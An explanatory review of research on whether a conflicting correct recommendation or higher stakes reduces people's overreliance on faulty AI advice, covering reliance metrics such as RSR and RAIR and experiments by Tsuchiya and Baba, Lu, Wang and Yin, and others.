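# Do a Conflicting Correct Recommendation or Higher Stakes Reduce Overreliance on Faulty AI Advice?

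## What overreliance on faulty AI advice is and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI advice means settling on an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. Usually the system recommends and a person decides, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the software's result beside it or a loan officer sees "reject" next to an application. Organizations keep a person in that role largely to catch the system's errors, but people often fail to do so. Both lay participants in experiments and trained professionals accept wrong recommendations that they were free to refuse.

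Advice is faulty when it is wrong on the case at hand, whatever the system's average accuracy. A system that is right 95 times in 100 still gives faulty advice the other five times. Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. The easiest way to reduce either error is to commit more of the other.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, define automation bias as the tendency to favor automated decision aids while ignoring information that contradicts them. They treat overreliance as one of the errors that result from this tendency. Early research on automation bias dealt mostly with aircraft cockpits. It distinguished errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, from errors of omission, such as missing a fault because no alarm sounded. People who follow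 faulty recommendations make errors of commission.

Overreliance can have causes other than automation bias. The person may not know enough to see that the advice is wrong, or may follow the AI as a policy, which may be sound. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that if an AI is more accurate than a person and its errors show no pattern that a human could detect, the person does best to follow every recommendation. Someone who does this overrelies whenever the advice is wrong but still gets as many cases right as they can. A count of overreliance therefore doesn't measure how often people reason badly. It doesn't measure trust either, because trust is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues note that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available.

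Researchers have tested two remedies that leave the AI unchanged. One is to show a second recommendation on the same case, from another person or another AI. If the first AI is wrong and the second source is right, the two recommendations conflict, which researchers hope will prompt the person to look more closely. For example, in *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants predictions from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the test cases, but they did not all err on the same ones.

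The other remedy is to raise the stakes, meaning the consequences of a right or wrong decision. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented bone disease in X-rays of computer-generated creatures. He told one group that the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus depended on their accuracy. He told the other group that it was life-threatening, with invasive treatment, and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below a stricter threshold. Changing the payment may not change how much participants think depends on their answers, so perceived stakes must be measured separately.

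### Advice at once, or after a first answer

Experiments on both remedies use one of two designs. In the concurrent design, the case and the AI's recommendation appear together, and the person answers once. In the judge-advisor design, which comes from older research on advice between humans, the person answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. The "judge" makes the final decision, and the "advisor" only recommends.

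A trial in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment follows the judge-advisor steps. The participant reads a short profile of a person, predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with a brief explanation. If there are several AIs, their predictions appear one after another. The participant then predicts again and may keep or change the first answer.

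Most studies use this multi-step design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 use a multi-step procedure and 4 use the concurrent one (some use both). The advantage of the multi-step procedure is that the first answer records what the person would have said without the AI.

Asking for a first answer before showing the advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues, who rely on this design, acknowledge that people who have already worked through a case may react differently to advice, may anchor on their own first guess, and may overrely less as a result. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, base their analysis on the concurrent design, which shows the advice from the start, because many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI's output appears. With concurrent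 advice, however, people may anchor on the AI's answer. When Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed an image-classification experiment that had used both designs, they found that participants who gave a first answer followed the AI less and were also less accurate in the end. The level of overreliance in one design is therefore a poor guide to the level in the other, and it is safer to compare groups within a single design.

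Johnson compromised between the two approaches by having participants diagnose the same 40 X-rays twice, first without the AI and later with it, in a different order. Pilot studies suggested that people did not notice the repeats. This design records a first answer without making participants commit to it just before they see the advice. But people are not perfectly consistent, so some of the changes between rounds will come from noise or practice rather than the AI.

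### The rates, and what they miss

The simplest measures need only the final answers. Johnson computes them for yes-or-no diagnoses in this way:

- Overreliance rate = wrong final answers on cases where the AI is wrong ÷ all cases where the AI is wrong
- Underreliance rate = wrong final answers on cases where the AI is right ÷ all cases where the AI is right

If a question has only two possible answers, anyone who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong must have given the AI's answer, but with three or more, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose a different wrong one. Careful researchers count those errors separately.

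The trouble with the overreliance rate is that the person might have made the same error alone. Someone who misreads an X-ray, sees an AI misread it the same way, and leaves the answer unchanged goes down as overrelying, although the advice may have had no influence. Schemmer and colleagues built two other measures to deal with this. Both look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

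- Self-reliance rate (RSR) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong
- AI-reliance rate (RAIR) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table sets the two approaches side by side for the eight possible sequences.

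| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Judged by the final answer | Judged by RSR and RAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct rejection | Raises RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Lowers RSR |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct acceptance | Raises RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Lowers RAIR |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No effect |
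| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correct rejection | No effect |
| Right | Right | Right | Correct acceptance | No effect |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | No effect |

Two studies that both report "overreliance" may be measuring different quantities, and the choice of measure can change the result considerably. Suppose an AI is wrong on 30 yes-or-no cases. A person working alone gets 18 of them right and 12 wrong, then sees the advice, gives up 6 of the 18 right answers, and leaves the 12 wrong ones unchanged. The overreliance rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. But RSR is 12 out of 18, or 67%, and the advice accounts for only 6 of the 18 final errors. Raees and Papangelis list another formula for overreliance, which divides the right answers abandoned because of the AI by all cases of initial disagreement. If the person was also initially wrong on 28 other cases where the AI was right, that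 formula would give 6 out of 46, or 13%.

RSR and RAIR require the person's initial answer, so a purely concurrent experiment cannot measure them directly. They also leave out every case where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or merely agreed with it. A second, correct recommendation might help most in these cases. If it leads someone to drop an error they shared with the AI, the final score improves but RSR does not change.

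Each rate is also easy to misread alone. A person who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero, and a person who always adopts the AI's answer has the reverse, but neither is telling good advice from bad. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But their RAIR was 30%, so they switched to the AI's answer about as often when switching was a mistake (28% of cases) as when it was right (30%). This looks more like a general reluctance to switch than recognition of wrong advice. These participants' accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

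### One hundred cases

None of these rates alone measures whether decisions improved. That requires counting correct answers, which a person can reach either by following correct advice or by overriding wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and the same figure works well for comparing remedies.

Take 100 yes-or-no cases on which the AI is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. A user with no remedy follows 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. One remedy makes the user warier of everything, and the two figures fall to 75% and 45%. Another remedy lowers only the second figure, again to 45%. (The half cases in the table are averages over many users.)

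| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 90% of 70 = 63 | 20% of 30 = 6 | 69 |
| Both kinds of acceptance fall | 75% of 70 = 52.5 | 55% of 30 = 16.5 | 69 |
| Only acceptance of wrong advice falls | 90% of 70 = 63 | 55% of 30 = 16.5 | 79.5 |

Both remedies lower the overreliance rate from 80% to 45%, but one adds more than ten correct answers and the other adds none. If a study reported only the overreliance rate, the remedies would appear equally successful. This problem occurs in published research. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report an overreliance rate and only 8 report an underreliance rate.

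Overall agreement with the AI is no better a measure. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest defining overreliance, across a set of cases, as following the AI more often than it is right. With no remedy, the user follows the AI on 87 of the 100 cases, well above the 70 it gets right. With the remedy that causes general wariness, the user follows it on 66, which is no longer overreliance by this definition, but the score is still 69.

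A remedy therefore has to be selective, meaning that it lowers acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. Slight selectivity may not be enough. The remedy in the middle row cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 35 points and acceptance of right advice by only 15, but it just breaks even because the AI gives right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. When an AI is right 70% of the time, each point of lost acceptance of right advice cancels the benefit of a drop of 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, points in acceptance of wrong advice. The ratio rises to 9 to 1 for an AI that is right 90% of the time, so a remedy has to be more selective to help at all when the AI is more accurate.

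With no selectivity, the remedy does harm. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and so follow both equally often, expected accuracy rises in a straight line with how often they follow the AI:

Final accuracy = (1 − AI accuracy) + (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × share of advice followed

The formula assumes yes-or-no decisions and an AI that does better than chance. If the AI is 70% accurate, each ten-percentage-point drop in how often people follow its advice means four fewer correct answers per hundred.

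Kokje and colleagues found something like the break-even case in a face-matching experiment, where 80 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one condition, participants saw its answer alongside the photographs. In the other, they saw it only if they asked, which they did on about 27% of trials. When the AI was wrong, participants in the on-request condition were somewhat more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant and there were few such pairs. When the AI was right, they were slightly but significantly less accurate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. The AI was right on about 12 pairs for every one it got wrong, so a small loss of accuracy when it is right can cancel a large gain when it is wrong.

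## The view that a conflicting correct recommendation helps people catch AI errors

Someone who sees only one recommendation has little reason to doubt it. Suppose an AI wrongly predicts that a married sales manager earns more than $50,000 a year. Accepting the prediction takes no effort, while rejecting it means building a case for the other answer from scratch, so the prediction becomes the default. If a second AI predicts less than $50,000, the person can see that the other answer is possible and knows that one of the AIs must be wrong. That is a reason to recheck the profile, where the person may notice that the manager works only 20 hours a week.

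If this is how the remedy works, the second recommendation only has to restart the person's own thinking, even if it is no more persuasive than the first. People who reconsider should also find fault with bad advice more often than with good advice. They should therefore keep more of their right answers when the first AI is wrong (a higher RSR), without rejecting much more of its advice when it is right (a roughly steady RAIR).

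### Conflicting advice from people

The idea is much older than AI advice. In a paper on group decision-making, Valacich and Schwenk look back on more than 20 years of research into two ways of building conflict into a decision. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to attack a proposal, while in dialectical inquiry, people argue over two opposing proposals. Earlier studies had found that groups using either technique did better than groups that relied on expert advice without conflict.

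The best-known evidence that a single dissenter matters comes from *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Asch asked college students which of three lines matched the length of a standard line. Everyone else in the room was working for him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous majority gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 trials. When one other person in the room gave the right answers, errors fell by three quarters, to about 9%.

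Asch then tested whether the partner had helped by being right or just by disagreeing. He planted a dissenter whose answers were even further off than the majority's, and errors again fell to 9%. When the dissenter was wrong by less than the majority, the majority's effect shrank by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were of the milder kind. It seems that a second opinion can weaken a wrong majority's influence without being right, but that people may adopt a wrong answer if it looks plausible enough.

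Asch's students could see the right answer for themselves, but people who consult an AI about income or reoffending cannot. The students also had to answer in public. The conformity effect itself may depend on time and place. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* describes a 1980 British replication by Perrin and Spencer that found almost no conformity.

Experiments with uncertain questions are closer to the case of AI advice. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky had students estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them estimates from two, four or eight other students and let them revise. Two estimates cut the average error by 27%, four by 28% and eight by 33%, so most of the benefit came from the first two. But the students discounted estimates that were far from their own. In nearly 40% of cases they kept their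 first estimate, although fewer than 5% of first estimates were right. They would have done better by taking the median of all the estimates, including their own.

People also seem to treat agreement with themselves as a sign of quality. *Psychology of advisor choice* reports an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which participants got no feedback on who was right. Advisors who often agreed with a participant had more influence than equally accurate advisors who agreed less. A second recommendation that conflicts with the AI will often match what the person already thought, so the person may give it more weight.

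### Unanimous and split AI panels

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Tsuchiya and Baba, who ran studies in Japanese with 348 online participants. In the first study, 260 people each judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: the income task, a recidivism task (whether a defendant would reoffend within two years) or a dating task (whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again). Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the AIs.

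The AIs were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a chain of questions about the profile. The trees were not all wrong on the same cases, so a panel of three agreed on some cases and split two to one on others.

When the three AIs split on a yes-or-no question, one side must be right and the other wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, the dissenting AI therefore provides the remedy, a correct recommendation beside the faulty advice. This is a demanding case for the remedy because two AIs back the wrong answer and only one backs the right one.

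The table gives the results for panels of three and for a single AI. For the panels, RSR and RAIR measure how participants responded to the majority.

| Task | RSR, one AI | RSR, three agree | RSR, two against one | RAIR, one AI | RAIR, three agree | RAIR, two against one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 49% | 21% | 60% | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| Recidivism | 73% | 42% | 75% | 36% | 54% | 31% |
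| Dating | 56% | 32% | 65% | 42% | 59% | 37% |

When all three AIs recommended the same wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one usually gave it up. In the income task, they kept it 21% of the time. When one AI recommended the right answer instead, they kept it 60% of the time, and this rate (RSR) rose by 33 points in each of the other two tasks. All three increases were statistically significant. This is a large effect for a remedy that requires no training and no change to the AIs.

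Participants' confidence also changed as the view would predict. It rose in all three tasks after unanimous advice and fell after split advice, so people evidently took the disagreement as a warning. In the income task, for example, confidence went from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the panel agreed, and from 3.47 to 3.26 when the panel split.

The other half of the prediction, that RAIR would hold steady, was wrong. RAIR fell from 90% to 46% in the income task, from 54% to 31% for recidivism and from 59% to 37% for dating, so participants who had started with a wrong answer became much less likely to accept a correction. Both changes may well have the same cause. The rates cover only cases where the participant initially disagreed with the majority, so in a yes-or-no task the dissenter always agrees with the participant. The dissenter therefore supports participants who were wrong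 as well as those who, like Asch's students, were right.

### Accuracy with one, three and five AIs

People made somewhat better decisions with three AIs than with one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, the median participant got 68% right with three and 64% with one. Both differences were significant. Tsuchiya and Baba found no significant effect of panel size in the recidivism task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

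When the panel of three AIs split, participants in all three tasks were more accurate after seeing the advice than before. This is encouraging for the view, but it compares the panel's advice with no advice rather than with advice from one AI.

Adding AIs could have helped people without helping them catch errors, because a majority of several imperfect AIs is usually right more often than any one of them. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. These AIs were too similar for their errors to be unrelated, but people could still have gained by following the majority. Across all cases, RSR showed no statistically significant increase with three AIs over one, as one would expect if people were not catching more errors.

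In panels of five AIs, the benefit depended on the size of the majority. Participants again improved on their first answers in every task when the panel split four to one, but did not improve significantly in any when it split three to two. With the three-to-two split, they also accepted corrections less often than when all five AIs agreed. RAIR was 31% rather than 99% for income, 22% rather than 68% for recidivism, and 24% rather than 63% for dating.

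Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this failure to confusion and information overload. Participants may instead have failed to improve because the profiles gave them little to go on. If the AIs' errors were unrelated, a three-to-two majority would be as informative as a two-to-one majority, because only the margin matters, and both would be right 70% of the time. But the AIs had learned from the same data, and the cases that divide five similar models almost evenly are probably the most ambiguous.

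### Why people follow a panel that agrees

People may follow a unanimous panel because they feel pressure to conform or because they take its agreement as evidence that it is right. A dissenter could help by relieving that pressure or weakening that evidence.

Studies of social pressure from machines have had mixed results. In a short review, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) contrasts two versions of Asch's experiment with robots, one that found significant conformity and one that did not. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with AI agents. Several agents shifted people's opinions more than one did, and people reported more pressure to conform. But those discussions had no right answers, so fitting in may have mattered more than it does in a prediction task.

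In Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, the evidence suggests that participants treated agreement among AIs as information more than they felt it as social pressure. They rated the pressure they felt at between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6 when advised by several AIs, about the same as with one. In the second study, 88 new participants saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features should have increased conformity if social pressure were the main force, but neither reliance nor accuracy changed significantly. Some participants said they felt obliged to go along with a majority, while others said they treated the panel as a vote.

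The view requires people to look at the case again, not just count how many recommendations agree. Tsuchiya and Baba did not record where participants looked or how they reasoned. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In its trivia tournaments, teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then settled on a final answer. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted what the teams relied on when they revised. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and the AIs' explanations for only 4.4%.

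As in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, teams in the tournaments held on to an answer that one AI supported, whether or not it was right. This time the questions were open-ended and the players wanted to win. Overall, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer in 64.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% overall.

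### Are the split cases simply harder?

Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned participants to a panel size, but they did not assign disagreement, which arose wherever the trees' recommendations differed. The unanimous and split results therefore come from different cases, and those cases seem to have differed in difficulty. Before seeing any advice, participants were less confident on the split cases in the income task (3.47 against 3.90) and the dating task (3.58 against 3.86), though not in the recidivism task. On the unanimous income cases, their first answers were already so accurate that the advice did not improve them.

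This difference could produce a gap in RSR even if the dissenting recommendation didn't help participants. Three similar models are most likely to all be wrong on a misleading profile, such as that of a young part-time clerk who happens to earn a high salary. A participant whose first answer was right on such a case may have been guessing, and would have had good reason to abandon the guess after reading three explanations that fit the profile. On a split case, the profile itself contains evidence for both answers, so keeping one's first answer is easier to justify. The gap also rests on little data per person. For recidivism under unanimity, RSR had a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 51 points. A spread that wide means most participants kept either all or none of their right answers, as would happen if each had only one or two relevant cases.

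The proposed remedy adds a correct recommendation to a faulty one, so the natural comparison is with a single AI, not with three that agree. RSR was higher on split panels than with a single AI by 11 points for income, 2 for recidivism and 9 for dating, while RAIR was lower by 13, 5 and 5 points. Much of the contrast between unanimous and split panels therefore reflects the harm that unanimous wrong advice does. The comparison with a single AI is rough because the single-AI figures cover both easy and hard cases. It may also understate how much a correct second recommendation could help against one faulty AI instead of two.

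The evidence for this view is weakest for final decisions. Among cases where participants initially disagreed with the majority, final accuracy was lower when the panel split than when it agreed (51% against 57% for income, 47% against 53% for recidivism and 48% against 57% for dating). Tsuchiya and Baba describe all three differences as non-significant in their text, although their table marks the one for income as significant.

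The two rates explain why. Suppose a dissenter changed them by as much as the table suggests on otherwise identical cases. For income, the dissenter would raise accuracy by 39 points where the majority is wrong and lower it by 44 where the majority is right. Accuracy would improve overall only if the majority were right in fewer than 47% of the disagreements. The break-even point is about 59% for recidivism and 60% for dating. An AI that is right 70% of the time, advising people who are right 64% of the time, would be right in about 57% of their disagreements if their errors were unrelated. The dissenter would then clearly reduce accuracy in the income task and raise it by one or two points in the others.

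Case difficulty could also explain the flat final accuracy. If split cases are harder, they would lower accuracy even if the conflicting recommendation helped. Neither this result nor the rise in RSR therefore settles whether the view is right. That would take an experiment that shows people the same faulty recommendation with and without a second one, as Lu, Wang and Yin did in their work on second opinions.

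## The view that a second recommendation lowers trust in good and bad advice alike

A conflict between two recommendations doesn't show which one is wrong. On this view, people respond by relying less on the AI overall. They reject some of its right advice along with some of its wrong advice, and their decisions get no better.

This view rests mainly on the three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024). They predate the panel study by Tsuchiya and Baba, but they include the direct comparison that study lacks.

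### Twenty film reviews

In Experiment 1, 428 crowd workers in the United States decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The reviewer's star rating determined the correct answer. Every participant saw the same AI's verdict, which was right on 15 reviews and wrong on 5. The control group saw no other advice, while three other groups also saw the verdict of a "peer", a crowd worker who had judged the reviews earlier without AI. The design was concurrent, so the results are overreliance and underreliance rates rather than RSR and RAIR.

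Lu and colleagues picked the peers from a pool of 34 workers. One group of participants saw verdicts from the three workers who agreed with the AI most often, another from three who agreed with it about half the time, and a third from the three who agreed least. Because the AI was right on most reviews, peers who rarely agreed with it were often wrong. The published agreement rates imply that the three sets of peers were right on about 72%, 52% and 42% of the reviews, so the peers who agreed least did worse than guessing.

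The table compares each group with the control group using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Fall in overreliance (d) | Rise in underreliance (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

All six changes were statistically significant, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. With the peers who agreed most, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. The rise in underreliance affected more reviews, because the AI got 15 right and only 5 wrong. On average, each person gained 0.6 of a correct answer on the reviews the AI got wrong (12% of 5) and lost 0.9 on those it got right (6% of 15).

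One benefit was that participants who saw the least agreeing peers were more confident in their correct answers than the control group was, while their confidence in wrong answers did not change significantly.

The significance tests treat all 8,560 decisions as independent, although each participant made 20 of them, so small differences look more certain than they are. A regression that accounts for differences between participants and between reviews is more trustworthy, and it also separates cases where the peer agreed with the AI from cases where the peer disagreed.

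### How often people followed the AI

The regression estimates the chance that a participant gave the AI's answer. It has an intercept, which represents the control group, and a coefficient for each kind of peer verdict. Both are in log-odds, which convert to a probability like this:

Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(intercept + coefficient))

When the AI was wrong, the intercept was 1.34 in log-odds, which converts to a probability of 79%. Disagreement from one of the most agreeing peers had a coefficient of −1.14, which lowers the total to 0.20, or 55%. The rest of the table was calculated the same way, and its figures apply to a typical participant and a typical review.

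| Advice on the screen | Wrong AI followed | Right AI followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79% | 87% |
| Peer disagrees (peers who agreed on 77% of reviews) | 55% | 67% |
| Peer disagrees (50%) | 59% | 72% |
| Peer disagrees (30%) | 49% | 73% |
| Peer agrees (77%) | 71% | 83% |
| Peer agrees (50%) | 64% | 84% |
| Peer agrees (30%) | 66% | 83% |

When a peer disagrees with a wrong AI, the peer is right, so the middle rows of the "Wrong AI followed" column show the effect of the proposed remedy, a correct second recommendation. It reduced the chance of following a wrong AI by 20 to 30 points, though participants still followed the AI about half the time. An incorrect second recommendation also made participants less likely to follow a right AI, by 14 to 20 points.

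Participants' rate of following the AI fell by more percentage points when its advice was wrong, but odds are a fairer basis for comparison, because the same change in odds moves a rate near 50% further than a rate near 90%. Disagreement from the peers who agreed on 77% of reviews cut the odds of following the AI to about 0.3 of their former level, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the figure for the peers who agreed half the time was about 0.4 in both cases. Participants seemed to distinguish good advice from bad only with the peers who agreed least, whose disagreement cut the odds to 0.25 of their former level when the AI was wrong and 0.39 when it was right. The AI was wrong on only five reviews, so this difference could easily be peculiar to those five.

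*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes "reliance loss", which comes from following an AI too often or too seldom, from "discrimination loss", which comes from failing to tell when the AI's advice is better than one's own judgment. In Experiment 1, a second opinion changed how much people relied on the AI but did little to help them tell when to rely on it.

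There is good reason to doubt that this would hold everywhere, because participants can hardly have read the reviews. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, which takes most people about a minute to read, and participants spent an average of 5 to 8 seconds on each. Someone who has only skimmed the first lines of a review has little to go on except the verdicts. Lu and colleagues reasonably argue that paid data labeling is done at a similar pace, but a doctor or loan officer who knows the case might use conflicting advice differently. Participants did spend slightly longer on each review when their peers often disagreed with the AI, so the conflict had some effect on effort.

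### The same verdicts under another label

Experiment 2 tested whether the source of the second recommendation matters. Another 516 people judged the same reviews with the same AI. Some of those who saw second opinions were told that a crowd worker had written them, and others were told that they came from another AI trained with a different algorithm. All the opinions actually came from the same crowd workers. Within each label, one group saw opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most, and another saw those from the workers who agreed least.

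The label made no significant difference to overreliance, underreliance or accuracy. All four groups rejected more correct advice than the control group did. Overreliance fell significantly in three of them, but not in the group that saw frequently agreeing verdicts with the AI label.

Accuracy fell significantly in two groups, the one just mentioned and the one whose second opinions were labeled as human and rarely agreed with the first recommendation. These groups differed in both label and level of agreement, and the tests again treated each decision as independent, so it would be rash to conclude that these two combinations are especially harmful. It is safer to conclude that second opinions did not help in any of the four groups.

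The experiment also tested the effect of labels rather than of real second AIs. A real second AI would probably misjudge different reviews than crowd workers do, so people might do better or worse with its advice.

### Why did agreeing peers lower reliance?

The table shows that participants followed a wrong AI 79% of the time when it gave the only advice, but only 64% to 71% of the time when a peer gave the same wrong answer. All three drops were significant. This is odd, because a peer's agreement ought to make people more willing to follow the AI. Agreement did have the expected effect in the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, where teams were far more likely to keep a wrong answer when one of the AIs had also given it.

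Lu and colleagues suggest that people use how often the two sources agree as a rough measure of the AI's accuracy, then adjust how much they rely on it in every case. Even the peers who agreed with the AI most often contradicted it on almost a quarter of the reviews, whereas the control group never saw anyone contradict it. The resulting doubt could carry over to reviews on which the peer agreed. This explanation fits the finding that reliance on a wrong AI fell least with the peers who agreed most often.

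This view doesn't fit all the results. If people had lost confidence in the AI generally, they should also have relied less on its correct advice when the peer agreed, but those declines were only 3 or 4 points and not significant. A more favorable explanation is that the second opinion led some people to look at the review itself, which would help most when the AI was wrong.

Experiment 2 produced an even stranger result when the second source was labeled an AI and usually disagreed with the main AI. When the main AI was right, the same kind of regression puts the chance of following it at 85% with no second opinion, 70% when the second source disagreed, and 55% when the second source agreed. General doubt could explain a drop below 85%, but not why agreement lowered the chance more than disagreement did, which may just be random variation.

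### Second opinions on request

In the first two experiments, much of the harm came from second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right. Removing only those opinions would require knowing in advance when the AI is right. But people may have some sense of when they need help, so Experiment 3 gave participants a "Request" button and showed the peer's verdict only to those who pressed it. The experiment divided 336 participants among a control group, a group with the most agreeing peers and a group with the least agreeing peers.

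Overall, the button for requesting a second opinion did no better than showing one every time. The two groups given the button rejected significantly more correct advice than the control group (d = 0.12 and 0.16), while overreliance and accuracy did not change significantly. Only 31 people in one group (34%) and 44 in the other (39%) ever pressed it, so Lu and colleagues analyzed those people separately.

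Asking for a second recommendation reduced reliance on wrong advice without a significant loss of reliance on right advice only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. With the peers who agreed most often, people who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 61% for similar people in the control group, and did not reject significantly more right advice. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but this difference was not significant. With the peers who agreed least often, people who asked also followed less wrong advice, but they rejected more right advice as well.

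This is the best result for second opinions in the three experiments, but it is also the least reliable, because participants chose whether to ask for one. People who asked had less education and less programming knowledge than people who didn't. They probably also differed in ways that no survey recorded, such as how carefully they read or how much they already doubted the AI. A careful, doubtful reader would follow fewer wrong recommendations even if the peer's verdict had no effect.

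To reduce this problem, the researchers matched each person who had asked for a second opinion with the control participant whose age, education, programming knowledge and other survey answers were most similar. But matching can only balance measured traits. The control group had no button, so nobody knows which of its members would have pressed it, and an asker's match may be someone who never would have. Only the comparison between everyone who had the button and everyone who didn't was randomized, and it shows more underreliance and no clear benefit. A better test would let everyone ask and then show the second opinion to a random half of those who did.

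The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. If the people who asked for the verdicts of the most agreeing peers did not reject more correct advice, the increase in that group must have come from people who never saw a second opinion. Perhaps the button itself made them wary, or the groups differed by chance. Or askers may in fact have rejected more correct advice, but 31 people were too few to show it.

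Asking only helps if people ask at the right moments. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates a similar policy with the roles reversed, in which a decision-maker works alone and consults an AI only when unsure. The policy worked well, and it worked better when the person's and the AI's strengths were more complementary. The crowd workers in Experiment 3 asked only slightly more often when they needed help. Those who used the button with the most agreeing peers asked on 51% of the reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% of those where it was right. With the least agreeing peers, the figures were 43% and 37%.

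### Research since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026). They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, and half also saw two partial verdicts from the same AI, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the partial verdicts agreed or conflicted, so their agreement could not help participants decide whether to follow it.

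When the partial verdicts disagreed, participants who could see the disagreement overrode 46.7% of the wrong overall verdicts, about the same as the 46.2% overridden by those who could not. When the partial verdicts agreed, seeing the agreement raised acceptance of right overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut overrides of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%.

The part of the display that mattered was the opposite of the one that mattered in Lu and colleagues' study, and it pushed people toward the AI rather than away from it. In both studies, though, acceptance of right and wrong advice rose or fell together. The effects may have gone in different directions because the advisors differed. In the car study, the overall verdict always sided with one of the partial verdicts, so any dissenting partial verdict was outnumbered two to one, and it came from the same AI. The second opinion in Lu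 and colleagues' study came from a stranger who had read the same review, which is a more independent source of criticism.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw an AI's two best answers to a question. Compared with people who had no AI, they were 17 points more accurate where the AI was right but only 5 points more accurate where it was wrong, which was not a significant gain. They adopted the AI's suggestion in 77% of the cases where it was right and, even with another answer beside it, in 61% of those where it was wrong. No group saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether the second answer reduced reliance.

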